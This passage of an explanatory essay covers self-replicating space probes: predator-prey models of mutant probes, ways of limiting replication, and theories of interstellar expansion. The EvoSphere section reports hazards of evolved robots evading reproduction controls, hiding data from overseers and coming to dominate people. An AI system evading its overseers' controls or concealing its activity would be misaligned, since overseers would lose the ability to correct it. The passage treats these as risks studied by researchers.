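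The two populations rose and fell in cycles of about 9 million years. Predators multiplied when prey was plentiful, then starved when it became scarce, which let the prey recover. The cycles gradually shrank until the numbers settled. If migration is slow enough to ignore, the equations give the final numbers. Predators hold steady when *cR* = *m*, so *R* = *m*/*c* = 1, or 1,000 prey at each star. The prey hold steady when *P* = (*b*/*k*)(1 − *R*/*K*), which is about 430 predators.

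Predator probes remove about 95 per cent of the prey probes that each star could support. But over 1,400 probes of both kinds remain, so Forgan concluded that predation is at best a weak explanation for why people haven't seen any.

He also varied some of the assumptions:

- When he made migration a million times slower, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but ended up at similar totals.
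- When the prey's growth rate varied from 0.5 to 2 between stars, the total kept cycling, with a main period of about 8.8 million years.
- When the stars could support between 5,000 and 30,000 prey, the total varied less and had no clear period.
- When the migration rate varied between stars, local cycles had different lengths, although predators and prey still rose and fell together across the network.

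Forgan told Universe Today that the total stayed high however "hungry" the predators were. But the runs in his paper keep the predators' own rates fixed, and the steady number of prey depends on those rates. If *c* were ten times larger, each star would have about 100 prey instead of 1,000. If it were a thousand times larger, the formula gives one, and bad luck could easily wipe out such a small population. The equations can't show such an extinction because they let a population fall to a tiny fraction of a probe and then recover.

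The simulation also doesn't test Wiley's objection, because predators are present at the first star from the beginning and never have to appear by mutation or catch up with a distant front. The stars also stay still, raw materials never run out and predators don't eat one another, but Forgan thinks removing these simplifications wouldn't change his conclusion. Leaving out cannibalism probably favours predation as an explanation, because predators that ate one another would leave more prey alive.

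### Mutants that replace the original probes

Forgan's predators starve without prey, as foxes would without rabbits. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, argue that this is unrealistic. A probe that lost the ability to recognise others as its own kind might treat them as raw material, but it would probably still be able to mine asteroids. In Forgan's notation, with their new terms added, their equations are

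d*R*/d*t* = *bR* − *kRP* − *uR*

d*P*/d*t* = *cRP* − *mP* + *aP* + *uR*

Here *aP* is the mutants' growth from mining. The term *uR* is the rate at which original probes turn into mutants, so it is subtracted in the first equation and added in the second. Chen and colleagues left out migration and any limit on total numbers.

They set *b* = 1, *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1, *m* = 0.2, *a* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.01, and started with equal numbers of both kinds. The original probes quickly died out, while the mutants multiplied exponentially. This happens whenever *a* is larger than *m*, which means that mutants can multiply by mining alone. Even without continuing mutation (*u* = 0), a single event that creates some mutants leads to the same outcome.

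After the original probes disappear, the mutants grow at a rate of *a* − *m* = 0.75, compared with 0.99 for original probes without predators. They therefore double about every 0.92 units of time instead of every 0.70. The spread through the galaxy would slow a little but not stop. Chen and colleagues expect new mutants to replace these in turn, and conclude that predators explain the absence of probes even less well than Forgan thought.

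The extinction of the originals is less certain. In the equations, their numbers fall once *P* exceeds (*b* − *u*)/*k*, or about 2, because every predator is assumed to be able to reach every original probe. In a real galaxy, predators 50,000 light years away would not affect a probe today. Mutants might replace the originals in the settled interior while other originals stayed ahead of them at the front. The mutants' chance of ever replacing the originals at the front would depend on their speed, as in Wiley's argument.

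Chen and colleagues also considered mutants that can't mine, with *a* equal to zero. The two populations then go through cycles much like Forgan's, or settle at fixed numbers if the mutants fail often enough. They advise designers against making a probe stop collecting material when it can no longer recognise its own kind, because linking the two abilities would make it more likely that one mutation affected both. The resulting mutants might feed only on original probes, which would hold back the expansion.

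This advice makes sense if the goal is to keep the number of probes growing, but that is the wrong goal for anyone worried about mutants, because it favours mutants that can survive without prey and spread everywhere. A mutant that uses other probes as raw material might also use satellites or cities, since they too contain large amounts of refined metal.

### Death, faithful copying and altered behaviour

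The word "error" covers three outcomes in these arguments. A lineage may die out, spread unchanged, or spread with altered behaviour. Only the last is the mutation that Sagan and Newman feared. The table shows the most likely outcome for each combination of hardware and description.

| | Description stays the same | Description mutates |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware stays accurate | Lineage spreads unchanged | Lineage may spread with altered behaviour |
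| Hardware gets steadily worse | Lineage dies out | Lineage dies out, perhaps after its behaviour changes |

Kowald's error catastrophe would therefore protect everyone beyond the 225 light years, because the probes would fail before reaching them. The probes might still be dangerous while their hardware was failing. For example, one with a worn radio receiver could start mining an inhabited system without noticing the inhabitants. If Ellery is right that codes and calibration can prevent both kinds of error, the lineage would last and keep behaving as its makers designed it to, including any mistakes in the design.

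Altered behaviour requires a longer chain of events. An error has to escape detection, change the probe's behaviour in a harmful way, and still leave it able to fly, mine and copy itself. In Hintze's experiments, most mutations to the replicating programs were lethal, and some lineages stopped mutating altogether.

Small probabilities could still matter over a whole galaxy. Suppose that one copying in a million contains an undetected error, that one such error in a hundred leaves a working probe, and that one working mutant in a thousand is a predator. The chance per copying is

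10^-6 × 10^-2 × 10^-3 = 10^-11

Over 10^11 copying events, the chance of at least one predator arising is about 63 per cent. If better codes made undetected errors a thousand times rarer, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent. These inputs are invented, and no one has measured any of them for a self-replicating machine. Forgan started with predators already present, and Chen and colleagues chose a mutation rate for convenience, so neither model shows how likely predators are to appear.

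Most of the other inputs are assumptions too.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring stars | About 5 light years | Astronomical measurements |
| Errors in stored data | Very rare after correction | Experience with computers, though not over interstellar voyages |
| Function lost at each copying | 5% in Kowald's model | Assumed |
| Rates of predation and failure | Chosen by Forgan and by Chen and colleagues | Assumed |
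| Chance that a mutation creates a working predator | No estimate | Unknown |

Proposals also differ widely in the replication time they assume. *Picogram-Scale Interstellar Probes via Bioinspired Engineering* gives about 1,000 years for Freitas's probe and a doubling time of 9 years for a more abstract design. Forgan's growth rate implies that prey probes would need more than a million years to double in number, even without predators. Increasing all his rates by the same factor would shorten the cycles at a single star but leave the final populations there unchanged.

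Biologists can measure rates like these in living populations. *gauseR* fits Lotka-Volterra equations to Georgii Gause's laboratory experiments, in which one single-celled species ate another. The fitted rates confirmed that the predators declined without prey, although the populations didn't follow the classic equations exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the corresponding rates for probes are unknown, so they interpret only the general shape of their results and leave the unit of time unspecified.

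## Proposals for limiting replication

Kowald, Forgan, and Chen et al. modelled probes that keep copying themselves until they break down or other probes destroy them. A designer could instead limit the copying from the start by withholding a part the machines need, sending them their instructions from outside, letting them reproduce at only one site, protecting their stored description against errors, or counting generations. The first three methods depend on people who can reach the machines. Error protection and generation counters are built into the machines, so they can work light years from home, but every machine must build and maintain its own safeguards.

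### Withholding a part

A replicator that depends on vitamin parts has what Freitas and Merkle call a "vitamin architecture", and its suppliers can stop it from multiplying.

Present robots need parts made by people to replicate, whether or not their builders want this limit. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* describes robots that Amira Abdel-Rahman is developing at MIT. They move like inchworms and join ready-made pieces into larger structures or more robots. A computer program calculates how many robots a job needs and controls when the existing ones build another. Hod Lipson thinks such machines could not multiply out of control because they depend on people for parts.

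In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, Ellery and Eiben propose keeping Ellery's planned lunar replicator dependent on outside supplies. The machines would get common salt from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without salt, they could not make one of their types of magnet or renew the chemicals they use to extract metals. Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, used in tool steel, magnets and electronic parts, would come from a central mine in asteroid debris near the Moon's south pole. People on Earth could stop replication by cutting off the salt, and whoever ran the mine could stop it by cutting off the mine's supplies.

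Withholding salt or metal would not stop replication at once. Ellery's design recycles its chemicals, so a factory with a good stock of salt could keep working and might share the stock with a new factory. Lunar soil also contains scattered grains of meteorite metal, which a machine might collect if it had enough time and energy. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that withholding salt would not work on Mars. They also expect traffic jams at the supply centres as the machines multiply, which would tempt the owners to open more centres and make control harder.

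Because nobody can deliver parts to another star, a probe could in principle carry a fixed stock of a sealed component that each copy needs and the machines cannot make. If each parent shared its stock with its offspring, a stock of 1,000 would allow at most 1,000 copies, however badly the software went wrong. One component for each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars would weigh 100,000 tonnes at a gram apiece, about a fifth of the mass of Freitas's probe without its fuel. The main difficulty would be finding a component that a general-purpose constructor could not learn to make in thousands of years. A password would not work, because the machines could copy it.

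### Broadcasting the instructions

In a broadcast architecture, a transmitter sends instructions one at a time to a machine that follows them without storing them, whereas von Neumann's machine carries its own description. Freitas and Merkle describe a broadcast machine as a remote-controlled manipulator that receives step-by-step instructions for building another. After enough rounds of replication, the operators can change the instructions so that all the manipulators make useful products instead.

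Machines controlled by a broadcast signal have no stored description, so they cannot pass on a mutation in it. They also stop if the signal stops, whereas NASA's power switch for the lunar factory works only if it receives a signal. Freitas and Merkle claim that broadcast control virtually rules out copying outside a highly artificial setting.

However, hardware errors like those in Kowald's model could still pass from one machine to the next. Freitas and Merkle quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, who compared such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any genetic change.

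A machine with enough memory could also record the broadcast and play it to its offspring, and then none of them would need the transmitter. The safeguard therefore works best for simple machines that have no room to store the instructions. Relying on one transmitter also adds risk, since a wrong instruction reaches every machine and anyone who captures the transmitter controls them all.

Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech part 3* proposes that people on Earth control all replicators in the solar system in this way. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so operators could notice mistakes and correct them. At a star 50 light years away, a correction would arrive at least 100 years after the mistake, and switching off the transmitter would have no effect for 50 years. The operators would also have to know in advance what the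 machine would find when it started digging. To fill the galaxy with probes, they would have to keep transmitting for 4 million years, even if the probes travelled at the speed of Tipler's fast probe.

### Breeding robots at a central site

Some engineers want their machines to evolve, because evolution might produce robots suited to mines, sea floors or planets that people do not know well enough to design for. To keep control of the robots, they would let them reproduce only in a central facility.

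Eiben, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, calls this kind of facility EvoSphere. Open Access Government's *Robot evolution* (2022) describes the prototype that his group was developing, which has three parts:

- a production centre, or birth clinic, which builds each new robot from a mixture of its two parents' specifications;
- a training centre, or nursery, where the new robot learns to control its body;
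- an arena, where mature robots work and compete to become parents.

The specification, or genotype, is a computer file, so mixing two is easy, but building the body is harder. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, explain that no 3D printer could yet make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors. Existing facilities therefore print some of the body parts, take the rest from stock, and use robot arms to assemble them.

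The Autonomous Robot Evolution project ran from August 2018 to December 2022, according to the publication record of *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (2019). Its simulated robots had the same kind of genotype as its physical ones, so a new robot could have one parent in the laboratory and another in a computer, according to the University of York's *Autonomous Robot Evolution's framework*. The university describes the project's long-term aim as whole populations of robots that could live and work for long periods without direct human oversight. A central site limits a population only while somebody supervises it, so it would be hard to combine with that aim.

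Eiben and colleagues list three hazards. The first is multiplication, in which the robots could become so numerous that they use up the local space, energy or materials. The second is maladaptation, in which robots evolve harmful ways of doing their assigned task, such as taking houses apart for the stones or cutting up car tyres for the rubber. The third is domination, in which robots that were cleverer, stronger or emotionally steadier than people might end up arranging people's lives, as parents do for a child. This could happen without violence, but people would lose some of their autonomy.

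Robots with only the intelligence of animals could be dangerous. Eiben and colleagues point out that ants and wasps achieve a great deal by cooperating, and that large numbers of such robots could do the same. Selection can also produce maladapted machines without any malfunction if the breeders measure the wrong thing. Hintze's software population died out this way when he selected parents only for using few resources.

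Eiben and colleagues propose three kinds of control:

- **Central reproduction.** The staff could count the robots, limit daily production, test each new robot before releasing it, and stop all reproduction with a kill switch.
- **Prediction.** Simulations could show where the population was heading, using detailed records from the robots. Eiben and colleagues accept that nobody can yet model this process realistically, but note that weather forecasts are useful without being exact.
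- **Value loading.** Designers could give the robots safe goals, such as having no wish to reproduce outside the centre. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

If a robot evades any of these controls and leaves more offspring as a result, its descendants may inherit that ability. Eiben and colleagues think it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the centre, but would withhold an essential ingredient as a further precaution. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing data, so they suggest fitting each one with a recorder like those in aircraft. Built-in goals could also change over the generations, so the centre would have to check that every new robot still has them.

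The robots' keepers could also weaken these safeguards. They might give extra energy to a robot with large eyes or an appealing voice, or be reluctant to use the kill switch. The robot would not have to plan this, since appealing features would spread if the staff spared the robots that had them. Eiben and colleagues add that people might come to see the robots as a form of life, and wonder whether shutting down their evolution was more like killing than switching off a machine.

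It would also be harder to hold anyone responsible, because the engineers design the process that produces the robots, not the robots themselves. Eiben and colleagues borrow a test from two philosophers, which requires that the robots' behaviour follow human interests and that somebody understand both how the system works and why it matters morally. They think monitoring could do much to meet the first requirement, but that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second.

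Of the three controls, the central site seems the most dependable on Earth, because it does not rely on the robots' goals or on accurate forecasts. The staff can reject a genotype before anyone builds the robot. But as Ellery and Eiben note, the kill switch leaves existing robots running, so it would not remove a dangerous type that the centre had already released. The population also cannot grow faster than the centre can build, which is why Ellery and Eiben reject central production for the lunar replicator, whose main appeal is exponential growth. Interstellar probes could not use a central site, because their makers would then have to launch every probe from the home world, one by one, as in Bracewell's plan.

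### Forbidding variation

In the EvoSphere, robots can vary but cannot choose where to reproduce. Ellery's lunar replicators could reproduce wherever they had the materials, but every copy should be the same. Ellery and Eiben compare the possibilities in a grid, simplified here.

| | One production site | Machines build their own copies |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Ordinary factory | Lunar replicators with error-correcting codes |
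| Varying copies | EvoSphere | Replicators that evolve freely |

Freitas and Merkle favour machines that cannot evolve. They point out that von Neumann's design tolerates some mutations because he wanted to know how machines could become more complex, and that manufacturing does not require this. Merkle also advised in 1989 against letting replicators mix their descriptions, as happens in sexual reproduction. The EvoSphere, by contrast, mixes descriptions for every new robot. A population of identical machines is easier to predict, but it cannot adapt if its builders misjudged the conditions.

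Ellery and Eiben would also prevent the lunar machines from sending messages to one another and from learning while they operate. To prevent learning, they would fix the connections in the neural networks that control the machines. Doing this completely is difficult because no two printed circuits are exactly alike and the networks would need some adjustment after manufacture.

To keep the description the same, the machines would use error-correcting codes, which add extra data so that a reader can find and repair mistakes. The simplest method is to store several copies and apply von Neumann's majority vote. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in each of five copies, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least three copies are wrong is about

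10 × (10^-6)^3 = 10^-17

but the description takes up five times as much memory. Spacecraft use more economical codes. One standard Reed-Solomon code adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair any 16 wrong symbols in the block. Engineers can also apply one code on top of another to reduce errors further.

Ellery and Eiben consider one copying error in 10^15 bits a desirable target. If a machine's description is 10^10 bits long, one copy in 100,000 would contain an error, so 10^11 copies would include about a million faulty ones. They accept that error-correcting codes may only slow evolution, not prevent it.

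A checksum can catch the faulty copies that remain. It is a short number calculated from the whole description so that even a tiny change almost always gives a different number. Before building anything, the machine repeats the calculation and compares the result with the stored number. In Freitas and Merkle's description, the checksum acts as an activation key, and if the numbers differ, construction stops or the machine marks itself for disposal.

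A 256-bit checksum has 2^256 possible values, so a random change passes with a probability of 2^-256, or about 10^-77. Even if all 10^11 copies were faulty, the chance that any of them passed would be only about 10^-66. For the million faulty copies in the example, a 64-bit checksum would already reduce the chance to about 5 in 100 trillion. Making it longer would gain very little in practice, because other failures are much more likely:

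- The checker can break. If it accepted everything in one machine out of a billion, there would be 100 such machines among 10^11. Any of them could build an offspring from a faulty description, including one that left out the checker.
- The hardware can wear out. The checksum tests only the description, so it would not reveal Kowald's errors.
- The original design can be wrong. The checksum would then preserve the mistake, as exact copying did for the Morris worm.
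- Somebody can change the description deliberately and calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature, which requires a secret key, would prevent this unless the intruder could also replace the checker.

Encryption could make the machines less dependent on a working error checker. The Foresight guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, recommend encrypting a machine's build instructions so that any copying error scrambles them. A machine that skipped the check would then still have no usable instructions. The encryption must spread a single error through the whole text, which many common kinds of encryption don't do. Encryption also would not catch errors that appear after the machine decrypts its instructions.

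Designers can also make mutations more likely to be fatal. Yudkowsky argues that human designs tend to be fragile because people, unlike evolution, do not reach them through small steps that each have to work. He suggests checking in advance whether any likely mutation would lead to another working design. None of the mutants in Hintze's first experiment could reproduce, which is consistent with this fragility.

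Codes, checksums and fragile designs need no contact with home, so they would work on a distant probe as long as its hardware did. Ellery therefore concludes that the codes would suit an interstellar probe but the supply switches would not. But Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone could safely allow limited learning or evolution, and warn that "partial control is more dangerous than no control". This seems too strong as a general rule, since a code that removes most errors reduces the risk. The warning does apply if, because of the code, people launch a machine they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

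### Counting generations

Error-correcting codes preserve the machines' design from one generation to the next, but they don't limit the number of machines. In 2022, Ellery proposed adding a replication counter modeled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide.

Each end of a human chromosome has a cap called a telomere, in which the same six letters of DNA, TTAGGG, repeat many times. A cell cannot copy the very end of the strand, so the cap loses 50 to 200 letters at each division. The cap starts with about 10,000 to 15,000 letters, and the cell stops dividing when about 4,000 to 6,000 are left. A cap that started with 10,000 letters and lost 100 each time would reach 5,000 after 50 divisions. Human cells typically divide 40 to 60 times, which is known as the Hayflick limit.

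The cells that produce eggs and sperm escape this limit by using an enzyme called telomerase to rebuild their telomeres. Otherwise, each generation would inherit shorter ones. Telomerase is also active in 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours, and most other tumours lengthen their telomeres by copying DNA from one telomere to another.

Ellery's machine would store its description in an array of tiny magnetic rings, a type of memory that resists radiation and that the Apollo computers used. A tail of blank memory cells would lead into the array, with one cell for each round of copying. Each round has four steps:

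1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets the number of offspring for the round, normally two.
3. The parent builds blank memory for the offspring, with a tail as short as its own.
4. The parent copies the description into this memory.

A dividing cell becomes two new cells and leaves no parent, but a machine still exists after building its offspring. The parent's tail therefore has to get shorter along with the offspring's, or the parent could go on copying itself indefinitely. Ellery considers removing a part more robust than lowering a number in software, because radiation can change a stored number.

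Suppose that each machine makes two offspring and then stops, and that the counter allows ten generations. The total number of machines is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^10 = 2^11 − 1 = 2,047

Suppose one machine develops a fault, inherited by its descendants, that resets the counter each time they reproduce. All the other lines stop after the tenth generation, while the faulty one keeps doubling. After 30 generations, its newest generation alone has about a billion machines. The faulty machines can outnumber the others without being faster or better, because they are the only ones still copying.

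Ellery thinks the tail would be reliable if each machine made one offspring per round. Making two offspring with equal tails requires a second counter, such as a toggle switch, to signal the end of the round. If the switch sticks, the machine may keep making offspring without shortening its tail again. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which faulty control of telomerase lets cells divide without limit.

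The second counter saves little time. In Ellery's scheme, parents take part in every round, so the population triples each round with two offspring per parent and doubles with one. Ellery calculates that reaching 1.5 million machines takes 13 rounds with two offspring and 20 or 21 with one. If each round took a year, the owners of a lunar factory would wait only seven or eight years longer using the simpler counter.

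As a last resort, Ellery would include a computer virus that disables a machine's neural networks if it starts a third offspring in the same round. Setting all the networks' connections to zero would be simplest, but metal whiskers might later grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits. Ellery would instead have the virus change the networks so that they could only output their own settings. The virus would need its own way of counting offspring, since a stuck switch might otherwise disable both safeguards.

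A counter made from a tail of memory cells could fail because a machine that can build the cells can also build too many. If a parent gave its offspring a full-length tail by mistake, the count would start again. Several counters would reduce this risk if a machine stopped whenever they disagreed. If three counters each fail independently once in a million copyings, the chance that all three fail in the same copying is 10^-18. But if a machine with one broken counter can still reproduce, its descendants need only two more faults to escape the limit, and these can happen generations apart. Cancers usually develop through a similar series of mutations.

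A counter would work at any distance from home, but limiting the number of generations also limits how far probes can spread. The table assumes that each generation travels 10 light years.

| Generations allowed | Machines, if each makes two copies and stops | Machines, if parents join every round | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,047 | 59,049 | 100 light years |
| 13 | 16,383 | 1.6 million | 130 light years |
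| 24 | 34 million | 282 billion | 240 light years |
| 10,000 | More than 10^3,000 | More than 10^4,700 | 100,000 light years |

Ellery suggests 24 generations for settling the galaxy. His total of 424 billion machines is higher than the table's because he adds up the population after every generation, which counts older machines repeatedly. Either total would be enough for every star, but the probes could not get more than 240 light years from their starting point, and only a few hundred thousand stars lie within that distance. To cross the galaxy in 24 generations, each generation would have to travel more than 4,000 light years, which would take about 35,000 years at the speed of Freitas's probe.

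A limit of 10,000 generations would let probes cross the galaxy in short hops, but it would also permit far more machines than there are atoms in the galaxy. To limit the number of machines, the makers would need another rule, such as never copying at a star that already has a probe. A generation counter also suits a single survey better than a permanent network, because probes that had reached the limit could not replace themselves.

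### Guidelines and law

The most detailed rules for replicators are the Foresight guidelines on molecular nanotechnology. According to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes nanotechnology, they came out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, whose participants included Drexler and Merkle. Under the June 2000 version, developers must not build replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discourage evolution in manufacturing systems and recommend records of all copying, built-in expiry dates, and dependence on broadcast signals or on vitamins that do not exist in nature.

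A self-replicating probe would break the first of these rules by design, because it has to copy itself from whatever it finds. The guidelines are also voluntary. The Foresight Institute followed the example of the safety rules for genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted in the 1970s, but NIH could withhold research money from institutions that ignored its rules, and Foresight had no such power. The head of Zyvex, the first company to support the guidelines, urged funding agencies to make them a condition of grants. Freeman Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious". Freitas and Merkle wanted national and international law to ban any replicator that could evolve or compete with living things for resources.

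The main rules for space come from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI makes countries responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which require government "authorization and continuing supervision". A government could supervise a company's replicators on the Moon, but not a probe 50 light years away, because correcting any mistake would take at least a century. Article VI could therefore mean that no government may authorise a private self-replicating probe, but nobody has tested that interpretation.

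The Outer Space Treaty does not mention self-replicating machines. Article VIII covers the ownership of objects constructed on a celestial body but does not settle who would have to supervise the tenth generation of a self-replicating lunar factory, which no person would have built or launched.

No treaty or national law appears to regulate self-replicating machines as a class, though some laws cover particular kinds or harms. A US court convicted Morris under a general computer-misuse law, and many countries regulate genetically modified organisms. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions models that copy themselves as a possible risk, but this concerns software. Product-safety law would apply to a dangerous robot on Earth, but it generally relies on a manufacturer who knows how many robots exist and can recall them. If the robots had built one another, there might be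 no such manufacturer.

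## Which probes would spread furthest and how far they could be trusted

Even if error-correcting codes kept every probe identical to its parent, the population could still change. Suppose ten groups on Earth each launch a probe of their own design. If one design spreads slightly faster than the rest, its descendants reach each distant star first, and far enough from Earth they are the only probes. Natural selection needs inherited differences between replicators, and here the designs already differed at launch.

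The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) bases a theory of interstellar settlement on this effect. It calls a travelling craft a "seed" and the star or other source of materials where it settles an "oasis". Whether a seed carries people, software or only machines, it builds an industry from what it finds and then launches more seeds, so the theory covers self-replicating probes.

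### Why the fastest colonists fill the front

Hanson's argument depends on five assumptions:

- Nothing travels faster than light, and technology has stopped improving, so latecomers cannot overtake with better ships.
- Each oasis has only a limited amount of material that colonists can use quickly.
- Nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.
- Colonists want different things, or some of them later change what they want, and each colony acts on its own preferences.
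- The expansion continues for long enough that small differences in speed add up.

Every colony has to decide how long to grow before it launches seeds. Leaving early saves time, but a young colony can afford only a few seeds, and dust and breakdowns destroy many of them on the way. Let *R*(*s*) be the resources of a colony that has grown for *s* years, *C* the cost of a seed, and *A*(*x*) the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive a journey of *x* light years. The expected number of survivors is

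*G* = *R*(*s*) / [*C* × *A*(*x*)]

If the seeds fly at speed *v*, the colonists advance at an average speed of

*x* / (*s* + *x*/*v*)

The front moves at the highest average speed for which *G* is at least 1. Hanson shows that *G* is exactly 1 at that speed, so on average only one seed from each colony at the front survives. If two usually survived, a colony could launch its seeds a little earlier, still replace itself, and pull ahead of the others.

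The table gives an invented example in which seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light and half of the remaining seeds fail every 10 light years. Over 100 light years their number halves ten times, so a colony that launches 1,024 seeds can expect one to survive.

| Years of growth | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
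| 50 | 4 | 20 light years | 250 | 8.0% |
| 100 | 1,024 | 100 light years | 1,100 | 9.1% |
| 200 | 65,536 | 160 light years | 1,800 | 8.9% |
| 500 | 1,048,576 | 200 light years | 2,500 | 8.0% |

In the example, colonists who wait 100 years do best. By the time they have covered 10,000 light years, those who wait 200 years are about 220 light years behind. Growth slows after the first century, which fits a general result of Hanson's that if the risk per light year is constant, colonists at the front don't leave until their growth has begun to slow. He inferred that settlers who think this way would not leave the solar system in earnest while its economy was still speeding up.

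Colonists who care about anything besides expansion spread slightly more slowly and fall behind. If a colony grows for 100 years and spends half its resources on science or comfort, it can launch 512 seeds instead of 1,024. Its range falls to 90 light years and its average speed to 9.0 per cent of light speed, which is only 1 per cent slower. But after 110,000 years its descendants are 100 light years behind the front, and the stars ahead of them are already taken. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson writes that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered". This can happen even if they survive and keep their priorities.

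Colonists at the front would also spend a lot of resources on making seeds tougher. If a journey normally requires a trillion seeds for one to survive, halving the failure rate per light year reduces the number to a million, and halving it again reduces it to a thousand. The first halving would justify using up to a million times as many resources per seed.

Hanson described the resulting way of life in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). The colonists' lives are "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries, and the colonists are rapacious because they ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. He added that they might still find happiness and value living this way.

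### What the front leaves behind

Most of the settled region would eventually lie far behind the front. In 1998 Hanson expected this area to be nearly empty, because colonists who fell behind would hurry after the others. He compared the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. A wave of colonists might have passed long ago, taken only what supported rapid growth, and missed the Earth, which would explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and matter. The theory also predicts a distant "wall" of fresh activity and some abandoned mines and launchers nearby, but no one has found either.

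By 2008 Hanson had noticed a weakness in the wildfire scenario. If colonists at the front sometimes left behind a few who no longer wanted to race outward, those few would soon fill the abandoned region. Hanson thought this likely, because it would use very few of the travellers' resources. The wildfire scenario is therefore a poor explanation for an empty sky. But leaving colonists behind increases the influence of the fastest colonists, since they choose who stays, and Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with fewer resources than an invader would need.

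### When speed would not decide the outcome

Hanson gave his 2008 assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. The most important exception is coordination, because fast colonists would have no advantage if all colonists kept to a common rule about how fast to expand. A government could enforce such a rule while the home system was growing or inventing quickly, because it could send better ships after anyone who broke it. For example, if a ship leaves at 10 per cent of light speed and the pursuers start 100 years later at 20 per cent, they catch it in another 100 years. If technology has stalled and they can reach only 10.1 per cent, the chase takes 10,000 years.

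The time to agree on limits is therefore before the first probes leave. A guest on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, suggested that people might want to settle some things for all their descendants while everyone still lives on or near one planet. Such an agreement could be easier to keep with machines than with people, because the makers could build an exact copy of the same limit into every probe. But if one group secretly launched a probe without the limit, that probe and its copies could still spread ahead of the rest.

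The advantage of speed also depends on where the colonists start. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said it would take a model to settle the question.

A simple calculation partly supports Wei Dai. Suppose two civilizations start 1,000 light years apart and one expands 1 per cent more slowly. If both travel in straight lines, the slower one is still the first to reach every star in a sphere nearly 100,000 light years across, about as wide as the galaxy. A small difference in speed matters much more between colonists who start from the same place, because the faster group then arrives first everywhere.

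### How little a first launch would need

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the strongest case that one launch could have enormous influence. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and automate any task. Their plan has four steps:

1. Robots on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They mine the planet and turn about half of its material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun. Each batch takes five years to process and put in place, and then powers more mining. Mercury is gone after 31 years.
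2. The collectors power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, that fire probes at other galaxies.
3. Each probe coasts for millions or billions of years, then slows down with its own rocket and lands a replicator weighing 30 grams.
4. The replicator builds the same kind of industry and launches probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

The table shows the results for three kinds of braking rocket. The last two columns show how long the collectors would have to run to launch all the probes, if they captured a third of the Sun's output and the launchers wasted half of that.

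| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These figures include spare probes: two per galaxy at the lower speeds, and forty at 99 per cent of light speed. At that speed, hitting a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. Two or three generations of replicators would reach nearly every star. A group that controlled the collectors for a few hours could, in principle, decide what happened in hundreds of millions of galaxies.

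The 30-gram replicator is the least certain part of the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg based the figure partly on the acorn, which can weigh a gram and grows into a tree, but an acorn has air, water and living soil around it. NASA's lunar seed was more than three million times as heavy as their replicator, and its designers never showed that it could make its own chips. But the plan would also work with a much heavier replicator. With one of 500 tonnes, close to the weight of the seed in Freitas's probe, the launches would take centuries or millennia, which is very little compared with the journey.

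Full closure and durability are harder to do without. A replicator flying to Andromeda at half the speed of light, for example, would travel for at least five million years and then have to make all its own parts in a galaxy that no one had visited. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe able to stay inert on a voyage between stars could do so on a much longer one. Marinko's point that engineers have hardly any evidence about machines older than fifty years applies even more strongly to such a voyage.

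### Why launching first may not mean arriving first

A later probe can overtake an earlier one. If a journey covers *L* light years, a probe that starts *d* years later at a higher speed still arrives first when

*L* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two speeds as shares of light speed. On the way to Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, a probe that flew at 50.02 per cent of light speed would beat one at 50 per cent by about 1,000 years, even if it left 1,000 years later.

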